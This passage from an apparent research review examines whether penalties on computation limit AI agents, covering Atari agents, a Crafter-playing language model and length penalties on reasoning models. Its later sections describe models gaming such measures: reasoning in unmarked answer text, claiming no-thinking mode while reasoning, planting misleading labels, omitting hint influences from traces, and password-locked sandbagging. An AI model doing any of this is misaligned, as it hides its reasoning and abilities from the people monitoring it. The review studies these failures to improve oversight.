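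*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) found a similar gap in models trained for the study. One model's stopping probabilities implied an average of 3.7 iterations out of a possible 8, but under the usual stopping rule it ran 7.8. A different training method, with a strong penalty favoring early stops, reduced the number of iterations run to 2.8. When the model processed 32 texts together, however, each text had to wait for the slowest, and the number rose to 4.4.

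Cutting iterations also weakened these models only slightly. A small model trained to run three iterations was about 0.02 bits per byte worse at predicting text than one trained to run eight. The gap between the smallest and largest models was 0.24 bits per byte.

### An Atari player that pays for each decision

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized an agent for decisions in a game instead of steps inside a network. They started from DQN, a reinforcement-learning program that plays Atari video games by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. The games run at 60 frames per second, and DQN normally chooses an action every five frames, or 12 times a second.

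Compute DQN chooses both an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, so it can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions a second. It receives a penalty c for each decision and none while it repeats an action. The number of decisions is a reasonable measure of its computation because, during training, each decision triggers everything the program does, including reading the screen, choosing an action, storing the experience and learning from it.

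For each game, the penalty per decision, c, was the total reward of a fully trained DQN agent divided by the number of decisions it had made. If DQN earned 50 points with 1,000 decisions, c would be 0.05, and the penalties would cancel DQN's entire reward. An agent that earned the same 50 points with 300 decisions would lose 15 and keep 35.

This method adjusts the penalty to the stakes of each game, which a single fixed penalty can't do. But the designers need a fully capable agent before they can set the penalty for a limited one. Also, if the trained DQN agent loses more points than it wins, the formula gives a negative penalty, which would reward the new agent for making more decisions.

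Orenstein and colleagues trained both agents on each game for 40 million decisions and averaged the results over ten runs. The table lists their two controls below the main comparison. Scores are percentages of a human player's score.

| Charged agent and its rival | Decisions per second | Games where the charged agent did better | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute DQN and DQN | 3.6 and 12 | 75% of 46 | 233% and 189% |
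| Compute DQN and a slowed DQN | 3.6 and 4 | 61% of 44 | 225% and 202% |
| Compute Rainbow and Rainbow | Just over 2 and 12 | 57% | – |

In the main comparison, the agent penalized for computation made 70% fewer decisions per second but usually played better. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. An agent that decides less often plays longer before it uses up 40 million decisions. Compute DQN saw between 262 million and 1.34 billion frames of each game, while DQN saw 200 million. Orenstein and colleagues report that the games with the biggest savings weren't consistently the ones with the biggest gains in score. That makes extra practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

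The first control tested whether playing more slowly improves scores by itself. The researchers retrained DQN at a fixed rate of four decisions a second, and the gap in average score between it and Compute DQN fell from 44 points to 23. Compute DQN still won on 61% of the games, but if each game were a coin toss, it would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The second control concerned how the agents learn. When Compute DQN repeats an action, it learns from all the rewards that arrive during the repeats, which can help it identify which actions led to reward. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, already learns from several steps at once. Adding the compute penalty to Rainbow cut its decisions about sixfold but improved its performance on only slightly more than half of the games. The evidence that the penalty reduces computation is therefore strong, but the evidence that it improves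 play is much weaker than the 75% figure suggests.

Orenstein and colleagues also varied the penalty from a tenth of c to ten times c on three games, with 10 million decisions of training. The agent decided less often as the penalty rose. In Pong, its scores hardly changed, even at very low decision rates, because it had learned to make more decisions just before hitting the ball and fewer while the ball was traveling away. In Breakout and Asterix, high penalties lowered its scores. Whether a given penalty makes an agent weaker depends on the task, and designers may not know the effect until they test it.

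### A language model that pays for its plans

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) penalized a language model for planning in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fends off creatures. Developers more often apply such penalties to written reasoning in mathematics and science. On each turn, the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, could either name an action at once or write a plan first. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

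More planning wasn't always better. The larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four turns and 0.349 when it planned every turn. Planning every turn used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four. Paglieri and colleagues think constant replanning makes an agent erratic. In a separate navigation task, the model that planned at every step doubled back the most. A modest penalty on planning could therefore make such an agent more capable.

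They trained versions of the smaller model with penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.005 per planning token. At the highest rate, the penalty for a 100-token plan is 0.5. The penalized agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores were largely unaffected.

This is puzzling because planning had seemed important in the main experiment, where the trained agent that could plan scored 0.387 and one trained never to plan scored 0.298. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the penalized agents had internalized planning, so that the network's weights now did what the agent had earlier done in writing. If they are right, the penalty moved the thinking into a form that wasn't penalized. But there are at least two other explanations. Plans might mainly help during training and stop mattering once the agent plays well. Or a few short plans might provide nearly all the benefit, and the penalty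 removed only unnecessary text.

A simple test would be to prevent both the penalized and the unpenalized agents from writing any plans after training:

- If only the unpenalized agent got worse, this would support the idea that the penalty had moved planning into the network.
- If neither got worse, written plans had stopped mattering, with or without a penalty.
- If both got worse, the short plans that remained were still doing useful work.

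Even the first result wouldn't show whether the agent was planning or relying on good habits. To find out, researchers could change the game's rules so that old habits fail, and see whether the agent still chooses sensible sequences of actions. They could also look inside the network for signs of goals several moves ahead, and check whether altering those signs changes what the agent does next.

### Robots and managers that pay for information

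In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) penalized agents for each bit of information they used from their observations, except for information they could have predicted. Training adjusts the penalty per bit to keep the agent near a chosen number of bits, so the penalty is the Lagrange multiplier on a capacity limit like the one Sims proposed.

Agents under the same limit in bits performed very differently. At 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot trained with this method scored 3,562, while a method that used a network with memory scored 1,978 and two simpler methods scored about 530. This method scored almost seven times as high as the simpler ones without using any more information, largely because its agents learned to predict what would happen next. The penalty didn't apply to the computation behind those predictions.

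The limit also changed how agents behaved in a driving simulation. Agents with fewer bits overtook fewer cars. They also kept farther behind the car in front, because driving close to another car requires more information about its position. Proponents of a cognition penalty hope for this kind of mildness, although the agents were avoiding surprises rather than danger as such.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents using few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they train for, and doubt that anyone can avoid this. But their limited agents coped better than others when observations went missing, a simulated robot became heavier or the ground became more slippery. Testing them only under training conditions would therefore underestimate their capabilities.

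*Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) applied the economists' penalty on mutual information to a simulated manager who sets an employee's pay according to output. The manager is penalized λ for each bit of information that the pay carries about the output. As λ rose from 0 to 1 and then 3, the manager chose flatter pay schedules and made less profit, and the employee was sometimes better off.

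In a version with four employees, the manager was also penalized for observing how hard each one was trying. If it didn't look, it could mistake effort for ability. The employees then worked harder for essentially no extra pay. Their extra output would add to the manager's profit, so a less attentive agent doesn't always do worse when others react to its inattention.

### When the price is too high

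As λ increased further, the manager's profit approached what it would earn by paying the employee nothing regardless of output, so a high enough penalty had in effect made the manager do nothing. Paying nothing requires no attention, but it gives the employee no reason to work.

Mu and colleagues then tried entropy regularization, which penalizes the manager for departing from purely random choices. As this penalty rose, profit quickly fell below what the manager would have earned by paying nothing. A penalty on information lets the agent choose a harmless default policy, such as zero pay, but entropy regularization forces it to behave more and more randomly.

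Language models can also stop planning without becoming idle. In early experiments, Paglieri and colleagues penalized invalid actions, overlong answers and too-frequent planning, and the model often stopped planning altogether. They dropped these penalties for their main experiments, but the agent trained never to plan still achieved about three quarters of the planning agent's score. Compute DQN can't stop making decisions entirely, because it can repeat an action for at most 40 frames.

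### Further training and outside help

None of these agents could rewrite its own program, change the penalty on its computation or build a successor. The experiments mainly address the first of the three tests, whether a penalty makes an agent less capable. They also provide some indirect evidence about further training and delegation.

The Atari agents show that capability can rise during training while the penalty on decisions stays constant. In Breakout, the agent halved its decision rate during the first million decisions, because it couldn't yet score well and gained most by avoiding the penalty. As it improved, decisions became more valuable and it made them more often again. Asterix followed a similar pattern. In Pong, the agent first learned to play well and only later learned to do so with fewer decisions. These changes all happened within the original training runs. A more direct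 test would take an agent that a penalty had left weak, train it further under the same penalty, and see whether it stayed weak.

Training also helped a small model slightly outscore a large one with far less computation. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.387 in Crafter with about 1,700 output tokens per game. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.379 with about 11,500. Each token also takes roughly a ninth as much computation in the smaller model, so generating its output took less than 2% of the computation the larger model used.

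An information penalty may even make further training easier. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent under such a penalty to push an object to different places, then reused what it had learned on three new tasks. It improved much faster on all three than a standard agent trained from scratch, although the standard agent eventually overtook it on the hardest one.

The evidence on delegation comes from people helping the Crafter agent. On its own, the agent never collected a diamond, which completes the game. When people wrote its plans, it succeeded after about 20 attempts. A charge on the agent's own planning tokens wouldn't cover those human plans. However, the agent didn't seek this help, and Paglieri and colleagues weren't testing whether it would.

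## Experiments with length penalties on reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Longer traces often make it more accurate, but its developers pay for every token. Many of them therefore train it under a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the trace grows. They want to cut costs and would consider a loss of ability a failure, but a designer of limited agents would be hoping for that loss.

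### How the penalty enters training

Developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyze a typical reward:

1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

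where γ is the penalty per token. This is a correct-only penalty. Some developers use an all-answer penalty instead, which subtracts γ × length whether or not the answer is right.

Under a correct-only penalty, a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one shorter than 1/γ tokens. But the model can't be sure its answer is right, so the relevant comparison is between expected rewards. If γ is 0.00005, for example, a correct answer that uses 10,000 tokens earns half the full reward.

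| Problem | Strategy | Chance of being right | Expected reward, correct-only penalty | Expected reward, all-answer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with five options | Guess in 100 tokens | 20% | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| Question with five options | Reason for 10,000 tokens | 90% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Hard open question | Guess in 100 tokens | 0% | 0 | −0.005 |
| Hard open question | Reason for 10,000 tokens | 10% | 0.05 | −0.40 |

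On the five-option question, reasoning scores higher than guessing under both penalties. If γ rises to 0.00008, guessing scores higher, because a guess is right often enough and incurs almost no penalty. On the hard open question, a guess is never right. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning therefore scores higher until γ reaches 0.0001, when even a correct 10,000-token answer gets zero reward. If the penalty applies to all answers, guessing scores higher once γ passes about 0.00001, so the model does best by giving up immediately.

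The size of γ can matter less than these figures suggest. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels γ, so a tiny penalty favors short answers as strongly as one a thousand times larger.

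### Training on the shortest correct answers

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, shortened a model's reasoning without an explicit length penalty. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of about 3,000 problems, and Lorup trained it to imitate the two shortest correct ones. Lorup then repeated the process with the new model and fresh problems. In about 9% of the training examples, the model instead read its own four attempts and worked out the answer again.

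The resulting model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 new problems, with up to 32,000 thinking tokens allowed on each. It got 82.0% of them right, compared with 82.2% for the original, and the statistical test indicates that the true difference is within one percentage point.

To find out which thinking had disappeared, Lorup interrupted the traces every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer immediately. The answer counts as formed once every later interruption produces the model's final answer. In the original model, 54% of thinking tokens on one set of problems and 64% on another came after the answer had formed. For the thinking that Concise-9B cut, the share was 86%. Most of the removed thinking therefore no longer changed the answer, and removing it did little to limit the model.

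Concise-9B also became faster at reaching answers. On 1,276 hard problems, Lorup compared it with the original model interrupted at the lengths where Concise-9B stopped. Concise-9B was right on 930 problems and the original on 866. Some of this gap arises because answers that end naturally tend to be better than those forced by an interruption, and correcting for that reduced the advantage to about 45 problems. The training had therefore improved how well the model performed with the same small amount of reasoning.

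The length penalty reduced accuracy at large token budgets. Lorup let the traces that had hit the 32,000-token limit continue to 80,000 tokens, and Concise-9B then solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 49, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Competition mathematics accounted for 15 of the 25. At the 32,000-token limit, the deficit had been only 4 problems, because the limit cut off more of the original model's long traces.

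Lorup also tested whether shorter traces limit a system that can run several of them. The table shows results on a separate set of 498 problems, with up to 64,000 tokens per trace.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Tokens per problem | Concise-9B | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 86.5% | 16,000 | 85.9% | 9,800 |
| Majority vote of four traces | 88.3% | 63,800 | 87.9% | 39,100 |
| At least one of four traces correct | 91.9% | 63,800 | 92.0% | 39,100 |

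Concise-9B kept pace with the original in both voting and repeated sampling, so shortening each trace did not limit what the system could do. A user could also use the saved tokens for more traces. When Concise-9B wrote two traces, and two more if the first pair disagreed or didn't finish, it scored 87.9% with 23,300 tokens per problem, which is better than a single trace from the original. However, when both models used this method, Concise-9B still solved about 20 fewer of the hard problems than the original.

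The main result comes from one model, with one training run per round. The same method saved only 1–4% of tokens when Lorup applied it to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much shorter traces. The method trains a model to imitate its own shortest successes, so it can't make the model's traces much shorter than those.

### Moderate penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty can save more tokens. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) penalized each token more heavily on problems that the model solved more often. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then used about half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy. It also became more selective, using 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. But Xiang and colleagues tested it with at most 4,096 tokens,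 so they could not have detected a loss like the one Concise-9B showed at 80,000.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried to penalize only redundant text. They treated passages the model wrote with relatively high confidence as the core of its reasoning, and penalized the remaining tokens when a trace ran too long. One version of the method cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6,252 tokens per answer to 2,313, and raised its average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 61.9% to 68.3%. Under the same method, DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 55.9%.

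The test conditions favored the models that gave shorter answers. Zeng and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, and the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7,737 on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. The limit must have cut off many of its answers, so part of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training that combined a length penalty with an effort setting, which changes how many tokens the model may use. After reinforcement learning, Beam did better on a software engineering test at similar output lengths, and its performance kept improving over a wider range of token budgets. The penalty itself may have contributed little to these gains, because the training also rewarded correct solutions. Still, Beam became more capable while under a length penalty, so the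 penalty alone did not keep its capability low.

### When training collapses

With a stronger length penalty or longer training, reasoning traces can shrink until the model no longer reasons well enough to solve the problems. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a conventional length penalty, and its accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. With further training, its answers became 89.9% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 13.4%.

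*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. All eight methods whose reward varied continuously with the length of wrong answers led to collapse. With a simple length penalty on all answers, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561.

Correct-only penalties were safer but not reliable. The table shows two runs that used the same reward and differed only in their random initialization.

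| Training step | Accuracy and tokens, stable run | Accuracy and tokens, collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 |

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong and the length penalty applies to all answers, the rewards differ only by length, so training favors shorter wrong answers. As traces get shorter, more answers are wrong, and all-wrong groups become more common. Penalizing only correct answers removes this problem because every wrong answer gets the same reward of zero, but it can still shorten answers too much in groups where every answer is correct.

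Lee and colleagues say that the push towards short answers grows without limit as the answers approach the same length, but in a group of 16, no standardized reward can be more than about 3.9 above or below the average. The push does damage because it stays strong however small the penalty is. In another of their tests, a length term on wrong answers caused collapse with only a thirtieth of the weight of the bonus for short correct ones. But the formula they print for that test gives short wrong answers a lower reward than long ones, the reverse of what their explanation assumes, so the run with the simple all-answer penalty is better evidence for it.

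Their remedy is to adjust the weight of the brevity bonus during training, raising it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cutting it by 5% when accuracy drops. With this and two other changes, the model used 62% fewer tokens and scored 88.4%, almost the same as before training. The method works by easing the pressure when capability starts to fall, so a designer who wanted a weak model would have to leave that safeguard out. The designer could then not predict how weak the model would become, since the two runs in the table ended 25 points apart.

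Penalizing tokens can also change how a model reasons. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, counted the steps in each trace. A model trained without a penalty averaged about 27 steps, while models trained with two different token penalties averaged 52 and 142, most of them very short. One of these penalties increased the average answer length from 3,513 to 5,009 tokens. Song and colleagues think the penalty interfered with the reward for correct answers, and the models compensated by taking many short steps.

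Penalizing the number of steps, with a smaller penalty for long steps than for short ones, gave better results. The model then averaged 21 steps and kept its accuracy. When long steps incurred the larger penalty instead, accuracy rose quickly at first and then collapsed.

A more general problem is that length is a poor sign of waste. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, notes that a reasoning trace may be short because the user's intention is obvious or because the model ignored the input and guessed something popular, and a plain length penalty treats both cases the same. In the developers' experiments, continued pressure to shorten traces removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to do without it.

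How far a reasoning trace can shrink without losing accuracy depends on the model. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on grade-school problems could be cut by 90%, and the model still got them right. Accuracy fell sharply only when answers became shorter than the model needed. A more capable model generally needs less writing for the same problem, so a length penalty that severely impairs one model may only make its successor more concise.

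### Hard problems and easy ones

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty does the most harm on hard problems because they need the longest reasoning traces. They add that wrong answers make the effect worse. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, a wrong answer gets zero reward whatever its length, which lowers the average reward that training compares correct answers against.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem and gets two right, one in 4,000 tokens and the other in 12,000. Without a penalty, both correct answers have a standardized reward of 1.73. With γ at 0.00005, the shorter one gets 2.33 and the longer one 0.90. Training still reinforces the long solution, but only about half as strongly as it would without the penalty. Suppose the model then gets all eight answers right on an easy problem, four in 4,000 tokens and four in 12,000. With the same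 penalty, the standardized rewards are 1 and −1, so training discourages the long solutions. By this calculation, long traces should disappear from easy problems first.

Peng and colleagues' results fit the calculation better than they fit the paper's argument. Under a plain length penalty, DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 86.9% to 77.2%, and its answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. On AIME problems, its accuracy fell only from 31.1% to 27.5%, and its answers shrank by less than a quarter.

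In other experiments, accuracy fell more on hard problems. In Lee and colleagues' run with the all-answer penalty, accuracy on AIME fell from 30% to zero. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares the same training with and without a fixed penalty per step. The penalty lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2.0 on an easier mathematics test. One way to reconcile these findings is that a penalized model first learns to cut its reasoning on easy problems, then does the same on problems that can't be solved briefly.

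### After the limit is lifted

A designer who wants a durably weak model needs to know whether its ability returns once the penalty stops. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this. They trained models with a cap on the length of each trace, and a trace that reached the cap without an answer received no reward. The cap therefore worked like a length penalty that applies in full at the limit. They then tested the models with much larger budgets.

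The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on 60 AIME problems after different kinds of training. The reinforcement-learning runs all used a cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a cap | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| The same, with a penalty for approaching the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| The same, with a strong KL penalty for departing from the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
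| The same, but a trace that reaches the cap may still give an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Imitating its own naturally short correct traces | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating its own traces after cutting them short | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Training with a cap made the model far better at the small budget and far worse at the large one. With a 64,000-token budget, the trained model used about 6,200 tokens on average, while the original used about 27,300. All 18 main runs, covering three models with two caps each, showed the same gain at the small budget and loss at the large one. Losses at large budgets were usually much smaller on science and coding tests. The Qwen model trained with the 8,000-token cap lost 2.2 points in science and 1.0 in coding.

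Zavidnyi and colleagues' imitation results help explain why Concise-9B lost so little. In their experiments, training on short traces that had ended naturally did no harm at large budgets, and Lorup's training examples were also of this kind. Training on traces they had cut short did more harm than reinforcement learning with a cap.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried to make a model trained with a 4,000-token cap think for longer. They removed the marker that ended its reasoning, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens but solved no more AIME problems, and gained only 2.7 points in science and 5.0 in coding. They conclude that the training had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early. The test is suggestive, but the original model's traces were roughly 22,000 tokens longer, so the extra 2,600 made up only a small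 part of the difference.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports similar evidence from models trained under different token budgets and all tested with 4,096 tokens. Models trained with larger budgets did steadily better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. On familiar kinds, raising the training budget above 256 tokens made no clear difference. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would therefore have missed the lasting effect of a small budget.

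A limit that changes only when a model stops reasoning does less damage to its performance. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to stop reasoning at 30,000 tokens. They inserted the stop marker at that point in the model's own traces and trained it only on the decision to stop. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.7% to 46.8%. On a coding test it rose from 28.6% to 42.5%, because the model had previously reached its length limit on 60% of the problems. Since the training left the reasoning itself alone, a little more training on when to stop would probably undo the limit.

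None of these researchers lifted the limit and then trained the model further. No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a length penalty, continues training and measures how quickly the lost ability returns.

Research on hidden capabilities offers an indirect comparison. Researchers train a model to do badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), altering the activity of selected circuits inside eleven such models recovered 90–101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning did. Recovery was weaker in some further tests, one of which recovered 44% in a version of Gemma.

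Fine-tuning doesn't always recover a suppressed ability so well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on a password-locked Mistral model. Full fine-tuning brought its accuracy to 28%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 58%. For a model whose ability other researchers had suppressed with circuit breaking, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 58% and examples brought it to 27%. A designer therefore can't show that an ability is gone by trying only one way of recovering it.

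A password-locked model still has the hidden ability, since the password brings it out. A model trained under a length penalty may have lost some of the skills that long reasoning requires, such as noticing a mistake after thousands of tokens and starting again, so its ability could return more slowly or only partially.

There is reason to expect at least some recovery, because reinforcement learning without a penalty often lengthens traces, as it did for the models in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that had a budget of 4,096 tokens. But training can reinforce a long solution only if the model sometimes writes one. Rewarding length directly might not help either. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), models rewarded for longer answers wrote more, but the later increases tended to come with repetition.

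The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released Speciale, a model variant trained "with a reduced length penalty" (developers quoted in Willison, *DeepSeek-V3.2*). DeepSeek (2025) reported that Speciale used more tokens and achieved gold-medal-level results in several mathematics and programming contests. But the developers also trained it only on reasoning data and added new material on mathematical proofs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Comparing finished models also doesn't show how quickly a penalized model would recover its capability.

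Zavidnyi and colleagues have published their trained models, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the cap's effects last. Researchers could take the Qwen model that scores 56.5% with 64,000 tokens, raise the training cap to 64,000, and count the steps until it reaches the original model's 78.8%. The capped training took 300 steps. If the model recovered in 20, the cap would be little obstacle to anyone able to train it further. If it still lagged after several hundred, while the original model improved under the same training, the cap would have permanently damaged its ability to reason at length.

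## Observed ways of lowering the charge without thinking less

An agent can lower a penalty on thinking without thinking less if some of its thinking isn't counted. This may have happened when the penalized Crafter agents wrote fewer plans and relied on the network's weights instead. Developers have also seen language models reason in uncounted text, omit from their reasoning traces things that influenced their answers, and tamper with clocks and time limits. Few of these models were penalized for their own thinking, so each case is limited evidence.

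### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Many language models have a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace between two markers before answering, and a no-thinking mode, in which they skip the trace. If a designer penalized only the tokens between the markers, the penalty would miss any reasoning the model writes in its answer.

*Mellum 2* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a JetBrains model, one trained to reason before answering and another, called Instruct, trained to answer directly. The team removed the reasoning traces from Instruct's training examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In an early run, Instruct began to reason anyway, in the body of its answers and without the markers that normally enclose reasoning. On one mathematics problem, it kept interrupting itself with "wait" and proposed to check online.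 A meter that counted only the tokens between markers would have missed this reasoning entirely.

The only length penalty Kojic and colleagues describe applied to answers near the maximum length, so Instruct gained from reasoning whenever the reasoning made a correct answer more likely. It therefore wasn't avoiding a penalty on thinking.

The developers then cut the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and cut it further the more of these words an answer contained. Near the end of training, answers to mathematics problems contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

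These counts don't show whether the model stopped reasoning or only stopped using the words. Kojic and colleagues also report that the words appeared 0.21 times per 1,000 characters with the penalty and 0.75 times without it. Combined with the counts, these rates imply that answers averaged about 2,900 characters with the penalty and 9,700 without. The penalty didn't count length, so the 6,800-character difference suggests that the model dropped much of its written reasoning instead of just rewording it. The words were also about 70% rarer in the text that remained, and rewording could explain that part of the drop in the counts.

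Instruct's score on AIME mathematics problems also rose from 29.9% to 41.7% during the penalized training. The developers could find out how much reasoning remained by interrupting its answers partway and asking for the result immediately, as Lorup did with reasoning traces. If the interruptions made Instruct much less accurate, it would still be using the text of its answers to reason.

### How much of an improvement is hidden thinking

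In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) measured a similar effect inside three models. For each model, they averaged the internal activity in each mode and treated the difference between the averages as a direction from no-thinking to thinking. They then trained the models only in no-thinking mode and tested them on 120 competition mathematics problems. As accuracy improved, activity in no-thinking mode generally moved towards thinking mode. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it moved by about two thirds of the original distance between the modes, while activity in thinking mode moved by only a tenth.

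To find out whether this shift caused the improvement, Liu and Honavar pushed the original models' activity in the same direction without training them. This alone produced 92–110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained versions. When they pushed trained models back, nine versions that had improved lost 42–79% of their gain. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. Two other versions had drifted away from thinking mode and become less accurate. Reversing their drift made them more accurate, so the losses in the other nine were probably not just damage from the intervention.

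A developer who charged only for marked reasoning would see these models improve at no charge, and might conclude that their performance-cost curve had risen. By these estimates, about half of the improvement came from unmarked thinking. The rest may be a real improvement in what the models can do without such thinking.

The experiment also suggests that words such as "wait" are a poor measure of reasoning. For each point of accuracy gained, the models that Liu and Honavar pushed towards thinking mode wrote 1.5 to 1.9 times as many such words as the trained models did.

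Turning off thinking mode is least effective for open-ended questions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and finds that visible reasoning became more common as the range of possible answers grew, even with thinking mode off. With the mode still off, an ordinary request to work step by step often brought the reasoning back, so a user could undo this kind of limit with a single sentence.

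### When a false label pays

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) discusses a training method that comes closer to a cognition penalty, because a correct answer earns a higher reward in no-thinking mode than in thinking mode. The model selects the mode by writing a marker, so it can write the no-thinking marker, reason in the answer anyway and collect the higher reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 in thinking mode and 1.5 in no-thinking mode, and thinking raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%.

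| Strategy | Chance of being right | Reward if right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once in no-thinking mode | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Think in thinking mode | 80% | 1 | 0.80 |
| Think in no-thinking mode | 80% | 1.5 | 1.20 |

The third strategy wins because the reward for brevity depends on the label, while accuracy depends on the thinking.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behavior, describes a similar problem with labels. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and another labeled the skills each puzzle needed, so that the researchers could build a varied set. The first model began adding comments that said simple puzzles needed sophisticated skills, and the second repeated these claims in its labels. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the second model. A designer who penalizes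 thinking likewise needs a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's own description of what it is doing.

### Traces that leave out influences

A reasoning trace can also become shorter by leaving out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, often a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint, and call the trace faithful if it does.

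Experiments have found mixed effects of length penalties on faithfulness. In some, penalized models still followed misleading hints but mentioned them less often. In others, models more often acknowledged relying on hints as the penalty shortened their reasoning, and this difference remained when researchers compared traces of the same length.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define faithfulness. One method counts a trace as faithful if it mentions the hint at all, while another counts it only if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer. If a prompt includes a teacher's note favoring option B, a trace that dismisses the note and then chooses B anyway is faithful by the first method but not by the second. A length penalty that removes such dismissals lowers faithfulness by the first measure and may raise it by the second. Moving the hint within the prompt also changes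 the results considerably.

Models can learn to hide what influences their answers without any length penalty. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often but rarely mentioned them. Researchers who study length penalties therefore need a comparison model that receives the same training without the penalty.

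A trace can also show a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be unobstructed, which fitted the hinted answer. A careful reader might notice the strained argument, but a search for mentions of the hint would find nothing.

Shorter reasoning traces may also make it harder to notice that an agent is evading a charge. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested how well one model could detect properties of another's behavior, such as cheating, from its output. They multiplied the share of real cases the monitor caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared, and found that longer reasoning traces generally gave higher scores. They list length penalties among the things that might make monitoring harder, but their result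 came from varying how much effort models put into reasoning, not from training them under a penalty.

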